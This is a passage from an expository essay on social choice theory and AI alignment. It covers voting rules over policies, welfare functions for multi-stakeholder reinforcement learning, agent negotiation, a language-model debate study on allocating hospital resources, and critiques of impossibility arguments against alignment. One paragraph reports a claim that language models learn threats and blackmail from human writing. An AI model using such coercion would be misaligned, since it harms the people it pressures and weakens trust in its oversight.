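Plurality voting is much harder to compute. In one example, stakeholders form a network in which each link is a state with two actions, one preferred by each of the stakeholders it joins. No policy can be perfect for two linked stakeholders, so finding the plurality winner means finding the largest set of stakeholders with no links between them, a standard problem with no known fast algorithm. Approval voting is also hard for thresholds above 7/8, but easy for thresholds up to $1/e$, where everyone can approve the same policy. The difficulty of computing the Borda count is an open question.

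All these rules give up IIA. In the scheduler example, "always $x$" and "always $y$" both have a total rank of 1.5. Suppose laboratory 3's return from $z$ falls from 2 to 0.5, while its returns from $x$ and $y$ stay at 1 and 0. Its favourite is now $x$, whose rank rises from 0.5 to 1. The totals become 2 for $x$ and 1.5 for $y$, so $x$ now beats $y$ although no laboratory's return from either policy has changed.

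The volume also depends on how an engineer describes the actions. If the scheduler has two buttons that both produce queue order $y$, the polytope gains a dimension and more of its volume lies near $y$. A policy that produces each order a third of the time still gives each laboratory a return of 1, but now has ranks of 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Laboratory 2 likes $y$ best, so it now appears badly treated, and quantile fairness will shift the policy in its favour. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but it is less clear how to handle near-duplicates.

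### Five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which makes $3^5 = 243$ states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse and return it to normal, or do nothing. Each stakeholder loses reward when an incident occurs at a warehouse they care about. The researchers multiplied each stakeholder's losses by a random factor to put the rewards in different units, and estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies.

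The table shows averages over ten simulated settings. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everybody gets the same return. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns. Both measures use returns rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
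| Highest minimum | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

In the first setting each stakeholder cares about a different warehouse, and in the second each cares about a random selection of warehouses. Quantile fairness has the lowest inequality in both. But with ten stakeholders its Nash welfare is lower than that of the Borda count and both versions of approval voting, so some of the equality may come from making the better-off worse off. Hall and colleagues show that a more equal outcome can even be worse for everyone. In their example, two people have costs of 1 and 2 in one outcome, and 3 and 3 in another. Both prefer the first, but the second scores better on the Gini index.

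The sum and the minimum do badly here mainly because the experiment scrambled the units. Voting by volume doesn't depend on the units, but neither does the Nash product or a sum of rescaled returns. The comparison includes neither of these, so it isn't evidence that voting by volume is better than they are.

Some of the Borda count's fairness in the table may come from the shortcut used to compute it, which includes only policies that give every stakeholder at least their most common level of return. In the scheduler example that level is 1, and only the equal mixture gives it to everybody, so the shortcut would miss the lopsided policies that actually win.

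### Sum, minimum and product

An operator who is willing to compare returns across stakeholders, or to fix a meaningful zero, can maximise a welfare function directly. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example. A robot taxi starts in neighbourhood A and has three time steps before it must recharge. A ride within A or within B takes one step and gives that neighbourhood's residents a reward of 1. Driving from A to B takes one step and earns no reward. There is no discounting.

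The first three rows of the table are fixed plans. The last two are random choices, made at the start of the shift, between serving only A and serving only B.

| Plan | Returns to A and B | Sum | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve only A | 3, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One ride in each | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Serve only B | 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A with probability 2/5 | 1.2, 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
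| Only A with probability 1/2 | 1.5, 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each welfare function selects a different policy. Maximising the sum of the neighbourhoods' expected returns means serving only A. Maximising the minimum means serving A with probability 2/5, which gives both neighbourhoods the same expected return. Maximising the product means serving each with probability 1/2, and A then gets the higher expected return because serving it is more productive.

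If the operator has a model of the process, these policies aren't hard to compute. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so maximising the minimum is a linear programme, and maximising the product is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

### Fair on average or fair every time

Both lotteries in the table are fair only before the coin lands. On any particular shift, one neighbourhood gets no rides, so the product of the rewards that the two neighbourhoods actually receive is 0, compared with 1 for "one ride in each".

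So the operator can apply a welfare function to the stakeholders' expected returns, $W(\mathbb{E}[R])$, or apply it to each possible outcome and then average the results, $\mathbb{E}[W(R)]$, where $R$ is the list of total rewards that the stakeholders receive in one run. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum. With the minimum or the product, the operator in this example would choose a lottery under the first method and one ride in each neighbourhood under the second.

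Each method has a drawback. The residents of both neighbourhoods expect 1.2 rides from the lottery with probability 2/5 and 1 from the plan with one ride each, so they all prefer the lottery if they rank policies by expected return. An operator who requires fairness in every run chooses the one-ride plan anyway, which violates the Pareto condition. An operator who maximises the welfare of expected returns satisfies Pareto but violates independence, one of the conditions behind Harsanyi's theorem. Only a weighted sum satisfies both conditions, but in this example a sum with equal weights leaves B with no rides.

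The fairness of a lottery depends heavily on how often the decision recurs. Over hundreds of shifts, the lottery gives each neighbourhood close to 1.2 rides per shift, so the actual outcome is fair as well as the expected one. If the taxi makes only one trip, or the system is allocating a kidney, there is no later chance to compensate the loser. Hall and colleagues see an advantage in automated allocation because a controller can measure how people have fared and compensate them as inequalities appear.

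Fairness within a run also requires memory, because the best action depends on past rewards as well as the current state. Suppose that two stakeholders have so far received 0 and 10, and the system can now add either 1 and 1 or 10 and 0. The first option has the higher product of new rewards, 1 against 0. But the second has the higher product of total rewards, 10 × 10 = 100 against 1 × 11 = 11.

Peng and colleagues handle this by expanding the state to include the accumulated rewards, rounded to a grid, and the number of steps remaining. They prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal if small changes in reward never cause large changes in welfare. But the grid needs one dimension for each stakeholder. With 100 possible values per stakeholder, two stakeholders need 10,000 grid points and five need 10 billion.

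They tested the method on a larger taxi problem, a 15 × 15 grid with two to five queues of passengers and 100 steps. With two queues, the geometric mean of the queues' rewards was 7.56, against 6.41 for the best alternative method. With five queues, it was 2.31 against 1.18. A policy trained on an equally weighted sum scored 0 in every case, because it left at least one queue with nothing. But when the aim was to maximize the lowest reward among two queues, the new method scored 3.0, less than the 4.1 scored by a policy that switched between the queues at fixed intervals.

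### Several learners and one team reward

In the taxi problem, a single system serves several stakeholders. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents that learn at once. Its example is two self-driving cars at a junction without signals. If both prioritise speed, they may collide, and if both prioritise caution, both wait. The cars do better if one favours speed and the other caution.

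In this method, each agent has a set of weights on side objectives such as speed and safety. A separate part of the agent chooses the weights based on what the agent can observe. Training rewards weights that improve the team's result, with a bonus when the agents' weights differ. In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks, each agent came to favour a different landmark. The success rate was 100%, against 80% for the best of three standard methods, which weighted all side objectives equally. In a pursuit task it was 96% against 91%, and in a StarCraft battle with eight units a side it was 87% against 80%. These are averages of only three training runs, and except in the landmark task, the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

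The "preferences" here are tools for reaching a team reward that the designers had already fixed. The method therefore helps agents coordinate in pursuing an objective, but it doesn't choose one for stakeholders who disagree. To build the team reward from several people's interests, the designers would have needed a welfare function or a vote.

### Agents trained on different welfare functions

When separate developers build the agents, no one can set the team reward. Stastny and colleagues studied this case in 2021, using the earlier game in which the sum favours B and the minimum favours S. They had agents play it repeatedly, and added a more complicated game in which two players move around a grid and collect coins.

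Two coins appear at a time in the grid game. The players can collect one of them only by stepping on it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the other. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total, but one player gains more from it. Under a welfare function that also penalises inequality, the other player occasionally gets to take a private coin.

Each agent learned a cooperative policy for one welfare function, along with a way to punish a partner that departed from it. The experimenters then paired agents that had trained separately. They scored each pair under whichever welfare function gave it the higher score, with 0 for a complete failure to cooperate and 1 for the best possible result under that function.

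| First player's welfare function | Second player: sum | Second player: sum with inequality penalty | Second player: either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same welfare function did well together. When their welfare functions differed, the score was 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. Presumably the low score arises when the player who gains less from the shared coin is the one trained to care about inequality. That player takes private coins, and its partner punishes this as cheating.

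An agent marked "either" accepts both welfare functions. It may switch to the other function if its partner's behaviour fits that one, and it punishes only behaviour that fits neither. Replacing the first player in the worst pairing with such an agent raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91.

A flexible agent can end up worse off than a stubborn one. In the game with B and S, suppose agent 1 will accept either the sum or the minimum, and agent 2 accepts only the minimum. They choose S, and agent 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents with different welfare functions get nothing. Both would do better under either agreement, so negotiation can violate the Pareto condition even when each agent pursues a welfare function that satisfies it. In the experiments, each agent also knew the other's rewards, which probably makes agreement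 easier than it would be in practice.

Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents that could discuss which principle to use. Language models make this easier to try. In a later attempt, Anantaprayoon and colleagues (2026) trained models to negotiate over invented moral dilemmas by playing against copies of themselves. But the copies shared a single objective, so the study didn't test the hard case of agents with different principles.

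### Two language models and eight patients

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) examines that harder case in a hospital setting. Two language-model agents debate for three rounds about how to divide scarce resources among eight patients. In each round, both agents propose an allocation and justify it. The study used two open models, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

Agent A consults documents that set out one of six ethical frameworks: utilitarian, egalitarian, Rawlsian, prioritarian (which gives extra weight to disadvantaged people), libertarian or care ethics. Its opponent is either agent B, which has no framework, or agent C, which is instructed to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. With 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two opponents, there are 600 debates.

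The measures all start from a need score, which is the share of a patient's needed resources that the patient receives. The utilitarian measure multiplies each score by the patient's chance of survival and adds up the results. The Rawlsian measure is the lowest score, and the egalitarian measure is the Gini index of the scores.

A resource counts as received if the patient gets any amount of it, which makes the problem simpler than the setting suggests. The sample group has enough ventilators and operating slots for everyone who needs them, and the agents can spread medicine and nursing hours thinly over all the patients. The only real shortage is of intensive care beds, with three available for the five patients who need one. The highest possible minimum share of needs met is 3/4, which the agents can reach by withholding beds from the two patients who each need four resources.

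These are some of the average scores for each agent's final allocation when A followed the Rawlsian framework:

| Debate | Lowest need score, agent A | Lowest need score, opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B (no framework) | 0.668 | 0.371 |
| A against C (biased) | 0.593 | 0.061 |

When Agent A debated the biased agent, its allocation was somewhat worse for the worst-off patient, and the biased agent still left somebody with almost nothing. Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce a fairer joint allocation than either agent would have reached alone. The scores can't support that conclusion, because the protocol ends with two allocations and each is scored separately. To show that the debate helped, one would need to compare the first round with the last, or have the agents agree on one allocation and score that.

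Giving a model documents about an ethical theory also did not make it score highest on that theory's measure. Against agent B, the utilitarian version of A scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, while the prioritarian version scored 5.54. The prioritarian version also beat the Rawlsian one on the Rawlsian measure, by 0.743 to 0.668.

### Does Arrow's theorem explain the disagreement?

Chaki and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to converge on a fair allocation to Arrow's theorem, and say that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair outcome. But the theorem is about rules that turn every possible profile into a ranking, and a debate about one group of patients gives the result for only one profile. We can't tell from that result whether a procedure satisfies IIA, because IIA concerns how the results for two profiles are related. A test would have to change the agents' views of one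 allocation, repeat the debate, and check whether the order of two other allocations had changed.

A hospital that used the same protocol every day would have something closer to a rule. If the protocol ranked the allocations, and the agents could hold any views about them, Arrow's theorem would imply that it violated at least one of his conditions. That still wouldn't explain why the agents disagree. A protocol that always adopted agent A's final ranking would produce a collective result every time, but it would make agent A a dictator. Fairness isn't one of Arrow's conditions, so the theorem doesn't show whether the outcome will be fair.

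It also matters whose preferences the protocol is meant to combine. If it combines the patients' preferences, a need score of 0.5 means the same for every patient, so the study already allows comparisons between people that Arrow ruled out. Ranking allocations by the lowest score then satisfies Pareto and IIA without a dictator. If the protocol combines the agents' ethical frameworks, there is no obvious common unit, and Arrow's theorem is more relevant. But most of the conflict in the study arises simply because there are three beds for five patients. A single doctor who found both the utilitarian and the Rawlsian view persuasive would face the same choice.

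## Do the theorems show that AI cannot be aligned with everyone?

Arrow's and Sen's theorems don't rule out aligning an AI system with everybody, if alignment means a consistent compromise that treats people equally. Some writers conclude from the theorems that no AI system can be aligned with everybody, or with humanity as a whole. That is true if alignment means giving everyone their first choice, but we don't need a theorem to show this, since one person may want a machine on while another wants it off.

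### From "no perfect rule" to "no fair rule"

Mishra argues that human feedback can't produce universal alignment. The part of the argument that uses Arrow's theorem has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers who train a model on several raters' feedback need a rule for combining the raters' preferences.
2. No rule meets all of Arrow's conditions.
3. Therefore, no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every rater equally.

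Both premises are true, although Mishra doesn't list unrestricted domain among the conditions. But the conclusion doesn't follow. The Borda count treats raters equally and satisfies Pareto, but it violates IIA. Someone who thinks IIA is essential to democracy has to argue for that separately.

There is also no unique rule because many rules treat people equally but give different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the alternatives $A, B, C$, four rank them $A, C, B$, nine rank them $B, C, A$, four rank them $C, A, B$, and two rank them $C, B, A$.

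| Rule | How it works here | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | $C$ gets 25 points, $B$ gets 24 and $A$ gets 20 | $C, B, A$ |
| Instant runoff | $C$ has the fewest first places and drops out, then $A$ beats $B$ by 12 to 11 | $A, B, C$ |
| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, for $A$ over $B$ | $B, C, A$ |

Mishra's advice that developers should disclose their voting rules makes sense because two companies could hire raters with identical preferences and still train different models by using different rules, and an auditor would need to know why the models differed. This would be good advice even if Arrow's theorem were false. Developers should also disclose which comparisons they collected and from whom, because in the earlier five-stakeholder example, the same method of fitting a reward put $A$ or $B$ first depending on how often $C$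 appeared in the sample.

From Sen's theorem, Mishra concludes that a democratic method can't let more than one rater build in a private ethical preference, and that any model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Neither conclusion follows, because a group can respect both Prude's and Lewd's rights if it gives up the Pareto condition, and with many other preferences the rights and the Pareto condition don't conflict.

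Mishra also recommends a family of models, each aligned with a particular group. But Arrow's theorem needs only two people and three alternatives, so it applies within almost any group. A model for like-minded users still has an advantage, because each of them gives up less in a compromise. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals may come into conflict. Halpern and colleagues add that a model tailored to one person may narrow the information that person sees and reinforce their existing views.

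### One population, one profile

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. One objection is that Arrow's theorem prevents the AI from combining those wishes. Measuring how strongly people feel wouldn't help, according to this objection, because Kalai and Schmeidler extended the impossibility to cardinal preferences. The AI would have to model people without the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

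This confuses that axiom, which is about one person's preferences over gambles, with Kalai and Schmeidler's continuity condition, which is about the group's preference. Giving up the axiom wouldn't remove the continuity condition. A common unit for different people's utilities would help. Finding one is difficult, but no theorem rules it out.

Another problem with the objection is that IIA links the results for different profiles, whereas an AI that works out humanity's wishes once has only one profile. The economist Paul Samuelson had already argued that a welfare function only has to rank alternatives for the preferences people actually have, so conditions that link different profiles don't matter. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, replied with impossibility theorems for a single profile. These theorems replace IIA with the neutrality condition from the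 example of Peter and Paul, which requires the group to treat all pairs with the same pattern of preferences alike.

Feldman and Serrano (2008) prove a simple version for two people. To illustrate it, we can use two laboratories that share ten hours of machine time and each want as many hours as possible.

- Suppose the group prefers a 9–1 split to 10–0. Laboratory 2 favours this change and laboratory 1 opposes it. The same is true of the change from 9–1 to 8–2, and of every further change down to 0–10. By neutrality, the group must approve them all, so laboratory 2 gets everything.
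- If the group prefers 10–0 to 9–1, laboratory 1 wins every dispute by the same reasoning.
- If the group ranks 10–0 and 9–1 equally, neutrality makes it indifferent in every dispute. It must then also rank 10–0 equally with a wasteful division that gives the laboratories 8 hours and half an hour. By transitivity, it ranks 9–1 equally with the wasteful division, although both laboratories prefer 9–1.

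Samuelson rejected neutrality with a similar example about sharing chocolates. As in the case of Peter and Paul, a group may reasonably care how much each person already has. For instance, the product of the hours rises from 0 at 10–0 to 25 at 5–5 and then falls again, so by this measure, giving laboratory 2 more time is an improvement only up to an equal split. Neutrality is more plausible in an election where we know only how voters rank the candidates, but it is hard to defend when an operator knows every stakeholder's return.

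Single-profile theorems also need people's preferences to be diverse enough, and a decision process usually provides this diversity. If no stakeholder's return is a constant plus a weighted sum of the others' returns, each possible pattern of agreement and disagreement occurs for some pair of policies. Rejecting neutrality is therefore the main way to avoid the impossibility. An operator can still require the group to treat two pairs of policies alike when everyone's returns are the same in both pairs, since ranking policies by the sum or the product of returns meets this requirement. For larger groups, Feldman and Serrano's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* uses a stronger form of neutrality, under which extra support for an alternative never counts against it.

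Even when a rule has to cover every profile, Arrow's theorem shows only that it fails for some profile. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* proves that a rule meeting all the conditions except transitivity produces, for some profile, a cycle through every available alternative. Whichever alternative the group then picks, it prefers another. But people may still find one of the policies acceptable. In the scheduler's cycle, using each queue order a third of the time gives every laboratory half of its highest possible return, and Arrow's theorem doesn't show that this is a bad policy.

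### Does humanity have a coherent objective?

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) use Arrow's theorem to argue that no definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial at once. They infer that humanity has no coherent objective, so it makes little sense to define alignment as serving humanity's best interests.

The first step is too strong, because maximising the sum of everyone's returns is a coherent objective without a dictator, and so is maximising the lowest return. Arrow's theorem excludes them only because it doesn't allow comparisons between one person's returns and another's. People do disagree about which objective to adopt, and Sornette and colleagues cite wars, colonialism and environmental damage as evidence of conflicting interests. This shows that humanity hasn't agreed on an objective, but it doesn't show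 that every possible objective is incoherent.

Sornette and colleagues also accept that life expectancy and material productivity have risen despite these conflicts. So a system could make most people better off without an agreed formula for the common good.

Most of their case doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. They argue that language models learn threats and blackmail from human writing, because people use these tactics when one side has much more power. They also argue that advanced AI would speed up decisions and remove the delays that have allowed incompatible aims to coexist. These claims may be right, but they need evidence about AI systems and institutions. The blackmail problem isn't about combining preferences, since a model that served only one person could also learn blackmail from its training data.

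### When ethical principles conflict

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, bases his argument on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, which he thinks may not apply to AI systems because an AI might be able to compare people's preferences and might not need to give people an incentive to report them honestly. (The incentive to report honestly is a requirement of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, not of Arrow's.)

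The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several impossibility theorems in this field. The simplest one that Eckersley presents uses four principles, which we can apply to these populations:

| Population | Number of people and their welfare |
| --- | --- |
| $P$ | 10 people at 100 |
| $Q$ | 10 people at 101 and 9,990 at 1 |
| $R$ | 10,000 people at 2 |
| $S$ | 10,000 people at 3 |

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make things worse. So $Q$ is at least as good as $P$.
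2. If enough people are badly off, an equal population of the same size is at least as good, even if its welfare is only slightly above theirs. Suppose 9,990 is enough. Then $R$ is at least as good as $Q$.
3. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the first is better. So $S$ is better than $R$.
4. Some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, however large. Suppose $P$ is such a population. Then $P$ is at least as good as $S$.

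The first three principles imply that $S$ is better than $P$, which contradicts the fourth. Any objective function that ranks all four populations must therefore violate at least one principle. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid this if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley argues that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system that makes high-stakes decisions, because people are deeply uncertain about which principle to give up. He recommends leaving some comparisons open.

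He proves that we must leave at least two principles uncertain. If we leave open only whether $P$ is at least as good as $S$, the other three principles still imply that $S$ is better. If we also leave open how $Q$ and $R$ compare, the system is left with only two settled principles: $Q$ is at least as good as $P$, and $S$ is better than $R$.

But the system still has to act. If it treats open comparisons as ties, it may move from $S$ to $P$, then to $Q$, and then to $R$. No single step is clearly a mistake, but the system ends up with $R$, which it ranks below $S$. Eckersley considers other responses, such as asking a human or doing nothing, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing also affects which people will exist.

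One person who accepted all four principles would still face this problem, so it doesn't come from disagreement between stakeholders. If the same people will exist whatever the system does, the problem doesn't arise, because ranking outcomes by total welfare then satisfies every principle that still applies. Eckersley's argument is therefore relevant to systems whose decisions affect births and deaths, but not to a scheduler that serves three laboratories. He conjectures that similar conflicts exist between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness.

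### Data sources in place of stakeholders

*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) applies Arrow's argument to learning from several environments, which are sources of data such as hospitals, phones or demographic groups. The alternatives are the models an algorithm could learn, and a model's score in each environment is its average error there.

Muandet requires a learning algorithm to choose consistently from larger and smaller sets of models, and to satisfy versions of Pareto and IIA. Rescaling one environment's errors must not affect the choice, and no single environment may decide everything. No algorithm meets all these conditions, and any algorithm that meets all but the last must follow a single environment.

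This is essentially Sen's theorem about strength of preference without comparison between people, and the condition on rescaling has the same role. Suppose a new diagnostic model lowers the error rate from 10% to 8% at one hospital but raises it from 4% to 5% at another. The average falls from 7% to 6.5%, so the new model looks better. But if an error at the second hospital does three times as much harm, the weighted total rises from 22 to 23. Someone who can't compare the harm of errors at the two hospitals has no basis for adding the error rates.

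The theorem's main contribution is to show that pooled training involves such comparisons even when nobody thinks of it as a vote. Federated learning, for example, trains one model on data that stays on many devices, usually by minimising a weighted sum of the model's errors on each device. Minimising this sum violates the condition on rescaling, which is reasonable if the errors are comparable.

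Some of Muandet's claims need correcting. He states the theorem for three or more environments and treats two as an exception, but it also holds for two if there are at least three models. His version of IIA, as he writes it, already limits the algorithm to each environment's ranking, so dropping the condition on rescaling would not avoid the impossibility. Dropping it would avoid the impossibility under the weaker version used in the proof. He also links the theorem to experiments in which new methods failed to beat standard training on unfamiliar data. But standard training in such experiments usually pools the data from all the environments, whereas the algorithm identified in the theorem follows only one.

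### Choosing which condition to relax

Conitzer and colleagues draw a more constructive lesson from Arrow's theorem. Developers who combine rankings must weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes, but many methods then become available. Social choice theorists have studied which desirable properties each method lacks, and their work can help developers choose among them.

The right conditions depend on the application. An online vote needs a rule under which nobody can gain by opening several accounts, but a show of hands at a meeting doesn't. Near-copies are rare among restaurants but common among a chatbot's possible responses. Conitzer and colleagues question whether every rater should count equally, since some may have more experience and others may just repeat what they have heard.

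They propose making the aggregation explicit. A jury, rather than a single rater, would rank the responses to each prompt. Developers would then combine the rankings with a chosen rule and train the reward model on the result. People could inspect the rule, but the trained model might not keep the rule's properties, because a reward limited to weighted sums of features could still reverse a unanimous preference.

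Halpern and colleagues describe two ways in which alignment differs from voting. Voters can consider every candidate, while a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who gave no feedback. An election also ends with the result, while a reward model matters only through the policy that developers train with it, and that policy can lack good properties that the reward model has.

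Developers also collect very little information from each person. Suppose six of ten raters prefer response $y$ and four prefer $y'$. If the six gain 0.1 each from $y$ and the four lose 1 each, $y'$ has the higher total. If the six gain 1 each and the four lose 0.1 each, $y$ does. Raters who always choose the response they prefer give the same answers in both cases, but raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal something about how much they care, because they make fewer mistakes when they care more. Halpern and colleagues report that, with one comparison from each rater, even the best method can lose more welfare in the worst case as raters become more consistent. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, and developers can then maximise any welfare function they choose. Better data can solve this problem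 but can't remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions.

Other critics doubt that preferences are the right thing to combine. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that people often become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences, as a study of kidney allocation found. A developer could try to correct for such effects, but that assumes people have "true" values behind their answers, and the correction could become an excuse for removing inconvenient feedback. Sornette and colleagues object that moral views change with circumstances. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many people came to see a refusal to share health data as irresponsible instead of principled. Developers can collect new preferences as views change, but that doesn't show whether the new views are better.

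In 2025 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that preferences don't adequately represent human values, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. One advantage is that people who want different things can often accept the same standard. For example, patients who would choose different treatments may all agree that a doctor should tell them the truth. This approach also gives a reason to ignore some preferences, such as a wish to humiliate another user, that a rule counting every preference would include. But people will not agree on every standard, and when they disagree, developers will have to combine people's views about standards instead of their views about outputs.
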